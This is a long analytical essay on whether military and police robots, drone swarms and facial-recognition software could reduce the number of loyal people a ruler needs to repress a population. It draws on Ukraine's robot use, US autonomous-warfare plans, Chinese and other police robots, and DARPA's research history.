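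Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 14,059 in May, and nearly all the growth came from more units adopting them. The number of units using robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in early June, so missions per unit hardly changed, at about 64 in January and 61 in May. These averages are only a rough guide to how much work each unit gets from its machines, because a unit may be a company or a whole brigade and can add crews without changing the count. But the ministry also reports a continuing need for trained operators, which suggests that the work still takes many people.

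Suppose a crew of three runs one ground robot, and the robot carries as much as eight soldiers. Then *c* is 3/8, or about 0.38. In the imaginary force of 20,000, a ruler who could count on 30% of his officers needed a *c* of at most 0.3 to suppress a nationwide uprising. At 0.38, he would not have enough loyal people even if machines did all the work.

The Pentagon is trying to reduce the number of operators needed per machine. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a contest, worth up to $100 million, for software that would let one operator direct many different drones and vehicles. The operator would state a goal by voice or text instead of steering each machine. Evaluators are testing whether the entries reduce operators' workload, and the Pentagon plans to publish the results when the contest ends.

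Supervising many armed robots is harder than moving them all at once. Chinese light shows have flown more than 10,000 drones together along paths fixed in advance. But an operator supervising armed robots in a city has to notice which of them has met a frightened child, which has broken down and which is about to shoot the wrong person. Commanders who cared little about such mistakes could give each operator many more robots, so a brutal ruler might reach a low value of *c* sooner than a careful army would.

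### The American build-up

The United States plans to spend heavily on these machines, though much of the money remains uncertain. The Trump administration's 2027 budget request included nearly $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for mass-producing cheap drones, according to National Law Review's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* (2026). The figure a year earlier was roughly $225 million, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*, which would make the new request more than 240 times as large.

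That comparison overstates the change, because the new sum covers purchases, research, training and maintenance across the armed services. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) gives a broader total of more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, which is about three times the 2026 level and about 5% of the $1.5 trillion request.

Congress had not settled the budget by the start of December 2026. The administration wanted $350 billion of its total to come through a separate bill, but Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported in late November that this bill was close to failing. Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of this one-off spending into the regular defence budget, according to their summary, *Defense, 2027*. Only some of that money would go to drones.

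The machines already in service are much more modest than the request. By late November, the US Army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones launched from aircraft or vehicles, to 11 divisions and three task forces. Ukraine had ordered about 15 times that number of ground robots by August.

In a memo signed on 29 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, an official who oversees the purchase and use of most American military drones and robots. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that the office can order the army, navy and other services to move money between programmes and can stop any system in its portfolio from entering service. Other parts of the Pentagon must clear their drone plans with the office before they contact Congress. The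 office at first reported to Hegseth's deputy, Stephen Feinberg.

The office covers small and medium aerial drones, ground robots, most unmanned boats, and the software for autonomy and swarms. The military services still run the largest programmes, such as the Air Force's drones that fly alongside fighter jets.

On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in the peacetime American military. The command is meant to spread robots through all the services, and the Pentagon is also creating careers for soldiers who specialise in them (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Hegseth argued that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that could adapt quickly, whichever type of drone was winning at the moment (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*,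 2026). Ukraine and Russia already had separate drone forces.

The Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in early December. A temporary team called Project Agincourt was preparing it under Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader who directed the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Both reported directly to Hegseth. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon was due to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command to begin limited operations by 1 October.

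Sources disagree on whether Congress must approve the new command. Vincent writes that a command of this kind must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law and must then notify Congress within 60 days. Trump re-established Space Command in 2019, which supports the second reading. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and special powers over budgets and purchases may require legislation.

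A Senate version of the annual defence bill would authorise a similar robotics command with more limited purchasing powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the idea in the final bill looked weak. But Project Agincourt's leaders say in their memo that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress passes nothing.

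### Does a separate command concentrate control?

The published plans for the new command mostly concern buying robots, training people and getting new equipment to the front quickly. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the retired Australian general Mick Ryan summarises the founding memo and says the command will support the existing regional commands, such as those for the Pacific and the Middle East. Orders to fight would still pass from the president through the defence secretary to the commander responsible for the operation, and adding a four-star officer who supplies the robots does not shorten that chain.

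The plan also keeps control divided among the services. Hegseth said in October that each service will set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Most of the money and contracts also stay with the services. A president who wanted to misuse the whole robot force would still have to deal with officers in every service.

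Concentration in software and oversight should cause more concern. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* reports that the July office can set and enforce common technical standards for the military's drones. Common standards do not require every robot to run the same program, and they can make it easier to replace one supplier's software with another's. But choosing one control system for everything would be much more dangerous than putting a new general in charge of buying the robots, because a single hidden loyalty or a single change to the rules about whose orders count could affect robots in every service.

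Outside scrutiny has also weakened. The rule about clearing contacts with Congress makes it harder for a worried official to warn legislators. Military Times reports that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025. That leaves fewer independent testers who might discover that a robot obeys the wrong person. Auditors found that the office now monitors only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast purchasing route.

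The new careers could produce a professional corps of robot operators with strong rules about lawful orders, like those of pilots and submarine crews. But the corps would be small and separate from the rest of the army, and a defence secretary could fill its senior posts with people he trusted. If the command later gained the power to operate the robots itself, instead of supplying them to others, the corps could provide the few loyal people needed to run a very large force.

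For now, the command mainly organises a build-up that was already under way. A change in who can update the robots' software or send them orders would matter more than the rank of the command's leader.

### What a ruler would still need people for

Controlling a population involves a different mix of tasks from fighting a war. Machines can already watch a city, follow a car and threaten anybody who enters a forbidden street, though people still choose the targets. These tasks are the easiest to automate because the ruler can define them by place or movement. For example, a drone can detect that someone is outside after curfew without any understanding of that person.

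Arresting people in their homes is probably the hardest task to automate. The arresting team has to find the right flat, get through the door, recognise the suspect among his relatives, restrain him without killing him and take him away. Guarding prisoners is also hard to automate, because over years of detention they fall ill, fight, offer bribes and plan escapes. Soldiers facing a crowd have to judge whether it is about to attack or go home, and sometimes have to persuade it to leave. Ukraine has made little use of its robots for any of these tasks.

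Machines can replace more people in some kinds of repression than in others. Suppose a ruler wants to arrest 1,000 opponents in one night. If a team of four can make two arrests in that time, he needs 500 teams, or 2,000 willing officers. Drones could follow the suspects and watch the back doors, but they could not replace the officers who go inside. Closing the parliament that night might take a few dozen operators and a fleet of machines much like those already in use.

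## How much of police work do machines now do?

By late 2026 machines had taken over much of the watching that police officers used to do, and a little of the patrolling. Officers also used remote-controlled machines to manage crowds and to kill people. No police force is known to have a robot that can make an ordinary arrest. Software has probably changed policing more than robots have, though robots get more publicity.

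### Robot patrols in Shenzhen

The best-known police robots work in Bantian, a part of the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen. Foreign news outlets reported the launch of a robot police station there in September 2026, but it was already in service by 10 July, when *坂田机器人警务站正式投用* (解 and 全, 2026) described it in the local press. The station has humanoid, wheeled and four-legged robots, drones, driverless patrol cars, and smart glasses for officers. The machines patrol, look for unusual behaviour, pass on alarms and help to find missing people. Commanders in the station watch the video and send out orders.

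According to NDTV Profit, officials say the robots assist officers rather than replace them, which frees officers for more urgent cases. The machines' abilities fit that description. One humanoid is about 1.38 metres tall and weighs roughly 40 kilograms, about as much as a twelve-year-old, so it could hardly restrain a struggling adult. The Ukrainian site Fraza's *Роботи-поліцейські почали патрулювати вулиці Шеньчженя* notes that nothing in the announcement suggests the robots may detain people or use force on their own.

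The patrols also advertise a local industry. The robots work in a district that 新华网's *走进深圳龙岗机器人街区* (2026) describes as a combined theatre, test ground and industrial park. In June, visitors watched robots dance and play in a band, and saw police robots on display. In November, as Shenzhen prepared for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, People's Daily Online's *Robots serve, patrol streets in S China's Shenzhen* (2026) showed street patrols alongside robots that served food and entertained visitors.

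A robot can do useful police work and also publicise its maker, but a film of it walking down a street doesn't show how much work it does. Better evidence would be how many hours it patrols, how many incidents it handles without help, and how many officers have moved to other duties. Neither 解 and 全 nor NDTV Profit gives any of these figures for Bantian. Robots are also used outside the showcase district. In February, police in Longgang, the larger district that includes Bantian, presented six kinds of robot that were already in use in shopping areas, stations and schools, according to *Роботи полицаи патрулират по улици в Китай* on the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg.

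A working robot may add little to police work, as with the humanoid that has directed traffic at a junction in Bantian, Shenzhen, since 6 March. Its arm signals follow the traffic lights, according to Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen*, so drivers would know when to stop without it. Its cameras also detect electric-bike riders without helmets, and it blows a whistle at them. Xinhua describes this as "substituting technology for police manpower", a stronger claim than the officials' talk of assistance. *深圳AI机械交警当值 繁忙时间路上指挥交通* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条, reported in March that the robot was still a pilot project and that later versions might help with breath tests and collecting evidence.

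Humanoid robots are still few compared with police officers. Xinhua cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Chinese sales of humanoids for all purposes would reach 28,000 in 2026. Even if the police bought them all, the robots would add only about 1.4% to China's force of roughly two million officers.

### Patrols and plans in other countries

American police have had more success with drones than with ground robots. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes how police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones from the roof of their headquarters to emergency calls in 2018. By 2023 they had sent drones to more than 16,000 calls. An operator flies each drone and sends its video to officers on their way. If the video shows that the trouble is over, the police can cancel the patrol car, so one operator can sometimes save two officers a trip.

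New York tried a wheeled robot, the K5, in the Times Square subway station in 2023. Its American maker, Knightscope, says it can patrol by itself, but an officer accompanied it during the trial, and it could not climb stairs. The police stopped using it within months. Tunisia's police put robots to a more political use during the pandemic, when they sent them to enforce a curfew. Robots suit this work because anyone on the street is a possible offender, and an officer miles away can question that person through the robot's loudspeaker.

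On 30 September 2026 Singapore opened a robotics centre for the Home Team, its name for the police, prison, civil defence and related services. The government has committed $100 million to the centre and wants humanoid robots to work alongside officers by 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). Edwin Tong, the second minister for home affairs, said the aim was to support officers, not replace them. At the opening, robots handled a mock chemical leak and searched a mock bomb site.

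The robots are also meant to search cells and check prison yards, which Tong says would give guards more time to help prisoners reform. But guards also see how a state treats its prisoners, and a government with worse intentions could use the same robots to have fewer such witnesses.

In August, the US Department of Homeland Security had no contract with Foundation, a company that builds humanoid robots for war. Despite its title, *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) reports only that officials had attended at least one presentation by the company and that any contract was still some way off. Foundation's founder, Sankaet Pathak, wants the robots to fill the gaps between watchtowers and drones along the Mexican border. Wilkins notes that even the best humanoids still have short battery lives and trouble with movement and dexterity.

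### Tear gas, electric shocks and crowds

Police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas, paintballs and an electrified riot-control tool, according to Isaacs and colleagues. In 2018 Israeli security forces used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinians protesting near the Gaza border fence. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets in Hebron and at the al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and a soldier decides when to fire.

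A drone with tear gas replaces the officer who throws the canister, and it can reach the middle of a crowd, where he could not. But the crowd may return when the gas clears, so officers still have to hold the street. Somebody also has to deal with people who are hurt or refuse to leave. A government that only wants to break up a rally can rely on such drones much more than one that wants to keep a square closed for a month.

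Electric-shock weapons are less useful against crowds because they usually stop one person at a time, and an officer has to be close enough to handcuff that person before he recovers. Axon, the American maker of the Taser, announced a drone with a shock weapon in 2022 as a response to mass shootings, then paused the project after protests. Isaacs and colleagues say the company made clear it might return to the idea. Axon also bought a maker of drones that fire a salvo of five blasts at 165 decibels, roughly 18 times the sound pressure of a handgun, which produces about 140 decibels. Noise, like gas, affects everyone nearby, including people who have done nothing wrong.

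### Finding a suspect and holding one

According to Lawfare, some Chinese patrol robots scan faces for wanted people and follow any they recognise until the police arrive, while others knock suspects over or fire nets at them. These robots help with the start of an arrest, but a person still has to untangle the suspect, search him for weapons, handcuff him and take him to a cell. A robot also cannot easily release someone it has caught by mistake.

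Robots can make an arrest much safer for the officers. In 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used one to take a gun from a man who had barricaded himself in, and deputies then arrested him. Robots might also allow smaller arresting teams. But the ruler in the earlier example, who wants to seize 1,000 opponents in one night, would still need 1,500 willing people if he sent three officers per team instead of four.

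### The Dallas killing

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and then barricaded himself in a college building. After negotiations broke down, officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. They drove the robot by remote control to a wall near Johnson and set off the explosive, which killed him. The police chief, David Brown, had approved the plan. It was probably the first time that American police had killed someone with a robot.

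Dallas had bought the robot to protect people from bombs, but its officers turned it into a weapon within hours. An inventory of armed police robots would not have included it. Any force with explosives and sturdy remote-controlled machines could do something similar.

The robot spared officers a gunfight at close range, but the killing provides no evidence that robots can overcome officers' refusal to use force. People chose the target, approved the plan, drove the robot and triggered the explosion. Any of them could have refused, but they had little reason to, since Johnson had just killed five of their colleagues. An operator might find it much harder to blow up an unarmed student in a square, even from a distance.

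American cities have since argued over whether to authorize such killings in advance. In 2022 San Francisco approved a police proposal to let robots use deadly force, then revoked its approval after a public backlash. Police in Oakland dropped a similar idea that year. Police in both cities had sought permission openly, which gave opponents a chance to object, while in Dallas there was no time for a public debate.

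### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that machines replace police labour concerns software. Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition in China using 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract, in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

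Only about a quarter of the episodes of unrest were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as calls for a change of leaders or threats of a boycott. The results were similar for each type. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, so news reports should give a reasonable picture of it.

The researchers began their weather comparison, described earlier, with 18 measures, including thunder, rain and visibility. A statistical procedure then selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They could then ask whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more software. In simplified form, their equation is

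unrest = *b*₁ × software + *b*₂ × weather + *b*₃ × (weather × software) + other terms

The other terms allow for lasting differences between places and for changes that affect the whole country. If *b*₃ is negative, software weakens the effect of the weather. In the basic version, *b*₂ is about 0.92 and *b*₃ is about −0.23, with everything measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much something varies. Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest therefore raises unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations in a place with an average amount of software. In a place with one standard deviation more software than average, the same weather raises unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less.

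The reduction was about half where the police had bought both more software and more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. This suggests that protesters had more to fear from police who could quickly identify them than from being filmed.

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. When the researchers also controlled for local income, population and government revenue, the 95% confidence interval for *b*₃ ran from about −0.51 to −0.02. So one standard deviation more software might have cut the effect of the weather by anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

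### Fewer recruits, but no robots

Police hiring fell and shifted to desk jobs a year after departments bought the software. Beraja and colleagues argue that the software does some of the work of street officers but creates work for people who analyse the results. They also checked whether changes in police hiring could explain the effect on unrest. Allowing for past hiring barely changed that effect, so the software seems to have helped independently of hiring.

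These results are good evidence that software can replace some police labour. Another possible explanation is that departments that spend more on technology have less left for salaries, although that would not explain the move towards desk jobs. The data cover only new recruits, so they cannot show how much the whole force shrank, or whether auxiliary police and contractors filled the gaps.

The study cannot show what robots would do, because its data end in 2020, before China's humanoids appeared on the streets, and it covers only technology that identifies people. Facial recognition can save the police a week of searching for a suspect, but officers still have to force him into a van. A robot that could make the arrest by force would replace a different group of officers, those most likely to face an order they want to refuse.

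### Surveillance in democracies and autocracies

Simple technology is enough for serious repression, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a June 2026 comparison of six AI systems from first idea to current use. Four are mainly surveillance tools: number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, facial-recognition vans used by 13 British police forces, a policing platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and facial recognition in the Moscow metro. The other two are an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud and Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended targets in Gaza.

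The Xinjiang platform collects medical, location and biometric data on the Uyghur minority, but it flags people for detention using simple rules, not advanced AI. The comparison found many of the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, including databases that combine information collected for other purposes and checks that users can ignore. For example, American officers must state a reason when they search the number-plate records, but they often give reasons too vague for an auditor to use.

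Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting software, shows how human control can become a formality. The military said that analysts verified each target, but investigative reports found that some spent only 20 seconds on each one, mostly to confirm that the person was male. A police officer supervising armed robots could come under similar pressure to approve whatever the software suggested.

Sania and colleagues chose systems with plenty of public information in English, and left the features that might prevent abuse for later research. Their comparison therefore cannot show how often surveillance leads to repression. One of their cases ended well, since Amsterdam shut down its fraud program after audits found it was biased.

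### Arresting the organisers first

By 2022, facial recognition in the Moscow metro had led police to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no one had planned a demonstration. The cameras located people, and ordinary officers arrested them.

A ruler can use far fewer officers this way, even without robots. Suppose that 200 people are organising a protest of 50,000, and that clearing the crowd would take 5,000 officers. If a team of four can make two arrests a day, ten teams can detain all 200 organisers in ten days. That takes 40 officers, less than 1% of the number needed to clear the crowd. The officers also arrest suspects one at a time, with no crowd present to persuade them to stop.

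Without software, finding the organisers would take far more people than arresting them. Watching one person around the clock takes at least four people, so watching all 200 organisers would take at least 800. Facial recognition could replace most of those watchers with far fewer desk staff. The ruler would still need the 40 officers who make the arrests, but he might never have to test whether the other 4,960 would obey him.

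Such surveillance used to require many more people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million people, and even more informers. It knew who most of the leading dissidents were, but 70,000 people still marched through Leipzig in October 1989. The police cannot arrest everyone they recognise in a crowd that large, and a protest that spreads through anger at a sudden price rise may have no organisers to detain. The Chinese study also found limits to prevention, as about three-quarters of the weather's effect on unrest remained even with the extra software. When prevention fails, the ruler has to send officers into the street, and a police force that has spent years hiring analysts may have fewer officers to send.

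## What part have defence research agencies played?

Defence research agencies, the public bodies that fund or conduct military research, supported work on robots for decades before anyone could sell them at a profit. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA paid for early self-driving vehicles, walking robots and drone swarms, and American police now use a robot dog from a company it funded for years. But commercial factories now build many of the machines soldiers and police use, so the agencies' importance is debatable.

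### How DARPA works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. About 100 programme managers choose projects and pay outside organisations to carry them out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), companies did 62% of this work by value in 2020, universities 18% and government laboratories 11%.

DARPA's managers usually stay for three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. They need approval from the agency's leaders to start a project, but do not have to submit it to a panel of outside scientists. They can also quickly end a project that misses its targets. This suits risky ideas, but the manager who starts a project has often left before anybody uses the results.

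DARPA sometimes offers a prize instead of a contract. A contest attracts students and small companies that would not otherwise apply for military money, and DARPA pays the prize only if somebody succeeds.

DARPA normally stops once it has demonstrated that an idea works. The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* describes three usual next steps. An armed service may buy the technology directly, a company may develop it further and sell it to the services, or a service may continue the research itself. Many projects stall at this point because DARPA's budget does not cover the later stages of development and the services can be reluctant to pay for something that disrupts their plans.

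Nobody knows how often the transfer succeeds. GAO, Congress's auditor, tried to find out in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), which covered 150 programmes that ended between 2010 and 2014, but DARPA's records were too inconsistent for a reliable count. In a closer study of ten programmes, GAO found that the two most important factors in success were demand from the military or the market and a long-standing DARPA interest in the field.

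### From a slow truck to the self-driving car

DARPA's first large robot vehicle was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck full of computers that steered by camera. Lockheed Martin, whose predecessor Martin Marietta built the truck in nine months, says it drove just over half a mile along a narrow road in front of 80 officials in its first public test in 1985. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective* gives the targets as 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. The truck reached only about 20 km/h before DARPA wound the project down.

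The truck also had a political purpose. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes it as part of Strategic Computing, a broad programme of research on AI and computers. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says that people at DARPA thought they could not win support in Washington for the original research plan. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, therefore built the proposal around three military machines that politicians could picture, which meant that some of the money for robot soldiers was really for computer science.

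In 2001 Congress, by then more ambitious than the engineers, told the Pentagon to make a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, as Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues recount in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). DARPA responded by holding a series of races for driverless vehicles.

In DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, the best vehicle covered about 12 km of a desert course more than 220 km long. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, averaged 30.7 km/h, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*. In 2007 the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars on a disused air base. Six finished the course of about 96 km, and Carnegie Mellon University's Boss won, averaging about 22 km/h. DARPA then declared its work done and left industry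 to commercialise the technology, says SwRI, an American research institute.

Industry took up the ideas and hired the people behind them. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, joined him. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) credits the races with major advances in civilian self-driving cars.

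The army has waited much longer. DARPA's RACER programme develops software for driving fast across rough country. In one set of tests in California, 12 driverless vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, according to the defence news site Joint Forces. They reached about 40 km/h but averaged only 16 km/h, about half of Stanley's average. Stanley had followed desert tracks along a route that DARPA supplied, whereas the RACER vehicles had to find their way around rocks, ditches and trees. In January 2026, 11 years after Congress's deadline, DARPA said that the software was ready for military and commercial users and that it fulfilled the original promise of the races (Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026)).

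### Robots that walk, swarm and fly

Boston Dynamics built BigDog with DARPA money in 2005 to carry soldiers' loads where wheeled vehicles could not go. It walked at about 6 km/h, climbed slopes of 35 degrees and carried up to 150 kg. DARPA then paid for a larger version, meant to carry 180 kg for 32 km without refuelling. US Marines took it on exercise in Hawaii in 2014 but found that the noise of its petrol engine would reveal their position. They shelved it the following year.

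After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, DARPA wanted robots that could work in places built for people. Its Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, gave each robot an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. DARPA interrupted the radio link so that operators could not control every movement. Three of the 23 teams in the final completed all the tasks, and the winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes. Several other robots fell over while trying to walk or open the door. The contest tested skills that police robots still lack, at a time when few companies expected to make money from humanoids.

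DARPA's OFFSET programme bears most directly on how many people a ruler needs. It began in 2017 and aimed to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 flying and ground robots through eight city blocks. The defence company Raytheon said that one person controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in the final field experiment, held at an army training site in 2021. That is about 0.008 operators per real drone, compared with 0.05 in the imaginary police force described earlier.

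Raytheon's ratio leaves out the people who placed, launched and repaired the drones. The swarm also only had to search and map buildings in a mock town, and did not have to judge how an angry crowd was behaving. Researchers led by Julie Adams of Oregon State University measured the workload of swarm commanders in the programme. The commanders' workload often passed the level at which the researchers would expect a person to struggle, but only for a few minutes at a time.

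DARPA's ACE programme trained AI to fight other aircraft at close range. In a simulated contest in 2020, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, although it had perfect information about his aircraft. In 2023, AI flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The safety pilots on board the AI-flown aircraft did not have to take over during the fights. DARPA did not say who won. Dogfighting is unlikely to be much use for controlling a city, but the programme also studied when pilots come to trust a machine, which is relevant to policing because police could misplace their trust in one too.

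In a newer programme called DICE, DARPA is seeking ways for groups of AI agents to coordinate without a central controller. Robots that worked this way would be harder for an enemy to disable by cutting off a control room, but operators who objected to an order would also find it harder to stop the robots by walking out.

### From a military contract to a police department

Boston Dynamics' legged robots show a fairly complete path from military research to policing. In the 1980s DARPA helped fund Marc Raibert's work on hopping and running machines at Carnegie Mellon and then MIT. Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992, and for much of its early years the company earned an important part of its income from military contracts, including those for BigDog and its successor.

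Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and said it would honour existing military contracts without seeking new ones. Boston Dynamics then turned to quieter electric robots, including Spot, an early version of which Marines tried in 2015. A smaller Spot went into commercial use in 2019, when the Japanese firm SoftBank owned the company. The robot went on general sale in 2020 for $74,500.

The Massachusetts State Police bomb squad borrowed a Spot robot in 2019, and the American Civil Liberties Union uncovered the arrangement through a public records request. New York's police leased one in 2020 and returned it early, in 2021, after a public outcry. In 2023 the city bought two for $750,000. Police have used Spot mostly to look inside buildings and inspect suspicious objects.

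Government contracts show that DARPA paid for BigDog, and loan and purchase documents show that police used Spot. It is less certain how much of BigDog ended up in Spot. The same company built both robots, drawing on its long experience of balance and walking, but Spot has electric motors where BigDog had a petrol engine and hydraulics, and commercial owners paid for much of Spot's development. DARPA also helped keep a team of specialists together for years, which may have mattered more than any particular machine.

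It took about 14 years to get from BigDog to the first known loan of a robot to police. DARPA's managers stay four years on average, so the agency would have replaced them three times by then. A reviewer in 2005 would have had to foresee that a noisy pack robot for the Marines might lead to a quiet robot dog that the New York police would use.

### Research bodies in other countries

China's closest equivalent to DARPA is a science commission under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. But universities and companies do much of the work, under a policy the government calls military-civil fusion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an estimate that 48 Chinese universities and 45 companies were working on unmanned or autonomous underwater vehicles by 2021. They also note that Tianjin's city government promotes dozens of such vehicles for both civilian and military use.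 The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has its own research institutes, so Chinese police do not have to wait for military technology to reach them through the market.

Russia created its Advanced Research Foundation in 2012, partly in answer to DARPA. The foundation supported Marker, an armed ground robot, and FEDOR, a humanoid robot that fired pistols in a publicity video and flew to the International Space Station in 2019. Neither is known to have entered service in large numbers. In its war in Ukraine, Russia has relied far more on cheap drones, many of them built from commercial parts.

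Israel's Directorate of Defense Research and Development belongs to both the defence ministry and the army. Its researchers have unusually close contact with the units that will use their work, and many engineers at Israeli robotics companies have served in those units. This should bring new technology into military use faster than in the United States, which also leaves less time for anyone outside the army to object.

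Unlike DARPA, India's Defence Research and Development Organisation runs dozens of laboratories and designs equipment itself. One laboratory developed Daksh, a remotely operated bomb disposal robot. Another developed plastic bullets that the government sent to federal police in 2017 for use against crowds in Kashmir. That case involved no robot, but it is an example of a military laboratory supplying a force that polices the country's own citizens.

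Britain divides this work among several bodies. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research for the armed forces and other parts of government. A separate fund, the Defence and Security Accelerator, ran competitions for the army, police and border agencies until 2025, when the government merged it into a new body, UK Defence Innovation. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency applies DARPA's methods to civilian science, including robotics. Parliament exempted it from the freedom of information law, so outsiders have fewer ways to learn what it funds.

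In 2019 Singapore set up a research agency specifically for domestic security, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX). In 2021 HTX tested a patrol robot that looked for people smoking in prohibited areas, selling goods illegally or gathering in groups larger than the pandemic rules allowed. HTX can design robots around the daily work of police officers and prison guards, while DARPA's robots are designed for soldiers and may suit policing only by accident. An authoritarian ruler who wanted his own research agency might therefore learn more from HTX than from DARPA.

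### Would the danger exist without these agencies?

DARPA paid for walking robots, software for crossing open country without maps, and swarms that one soldier can direct through a town. These technologies had almost no customers at the time. A delivery company would pay for a van that follows a road, but it has little reason to pay for a machine that enters a building whose occupants want to destroy it, so military money was especially important for tasks of that kind. Many of the researchers who now work for civilian companies trained on these military projects and in the driverless races.

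Japan and Germany made some of the same advances without DARPA. *A Brief History of Automated Driving* dates the first automated road vehicle that could perceive its surroundings to 1977, at Tsukuba in Japan. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns's group built a self-driving van in the 1980s. In a test that Dyna-Vision describes, the van accelerated along a painted line to about 36 km/h, and in 1987 it reached 96 km/h on an empty motorway, far faster than DARPA's truck at the time. The van is good evidence that DARPA was not the only possible source of self-driving vehicles, though it is poor evidence that they can be developed without military institutions, because Dickmanns worked at a university for German officers.

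The low price of today's machines is the strongest evidence against blaming the agencies for them. Unitree, a Chinese company founded in 2016, introduced a robot dog in 2023 for about $1,600, while Spot had gone on sale at $74,500. For the price of one Spot, a police chief could buy 46 of these smaller, less capable robots, and a large fleet matters more to a ruler than one excellent machine. Chinese manufacturers brought the price down by making their own motors and selling to students, hobbyists and businesses.

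The drones that transformed the war in Ukraine came largely from hobby racing and the market for aerial photography. Soldiers and volunteers attached explosives to them, saw what failed and changed the design within weeks. In 2023 Ukraine set up an agency, Brave1, which sped up this process by giving grants to inventors and connecting them with army units.

Congress gave DARPA $4.122 billion for 2024, while the administration requested about 13 times as much for the Pentagon's drone-buying office for 2027. Research money can make a new kind of robot possible, but a ruler would need a purchasing budget to buy the tens of thousands of robots that would let him do without most of his police.

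Defence research agencies probably did more to get these robots developed in the first place than to bring about the numbers in use today. They may still greatly reduce the number of people needed to run the robots, because commercial buyers rarely need one person to direct 130 robots among people who are trying to escape or fight back. Among DARPA's programmes, OFFSET's swarm software could more plausibly help a self-coup than BigDog could.

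### How military money changes civilian AI

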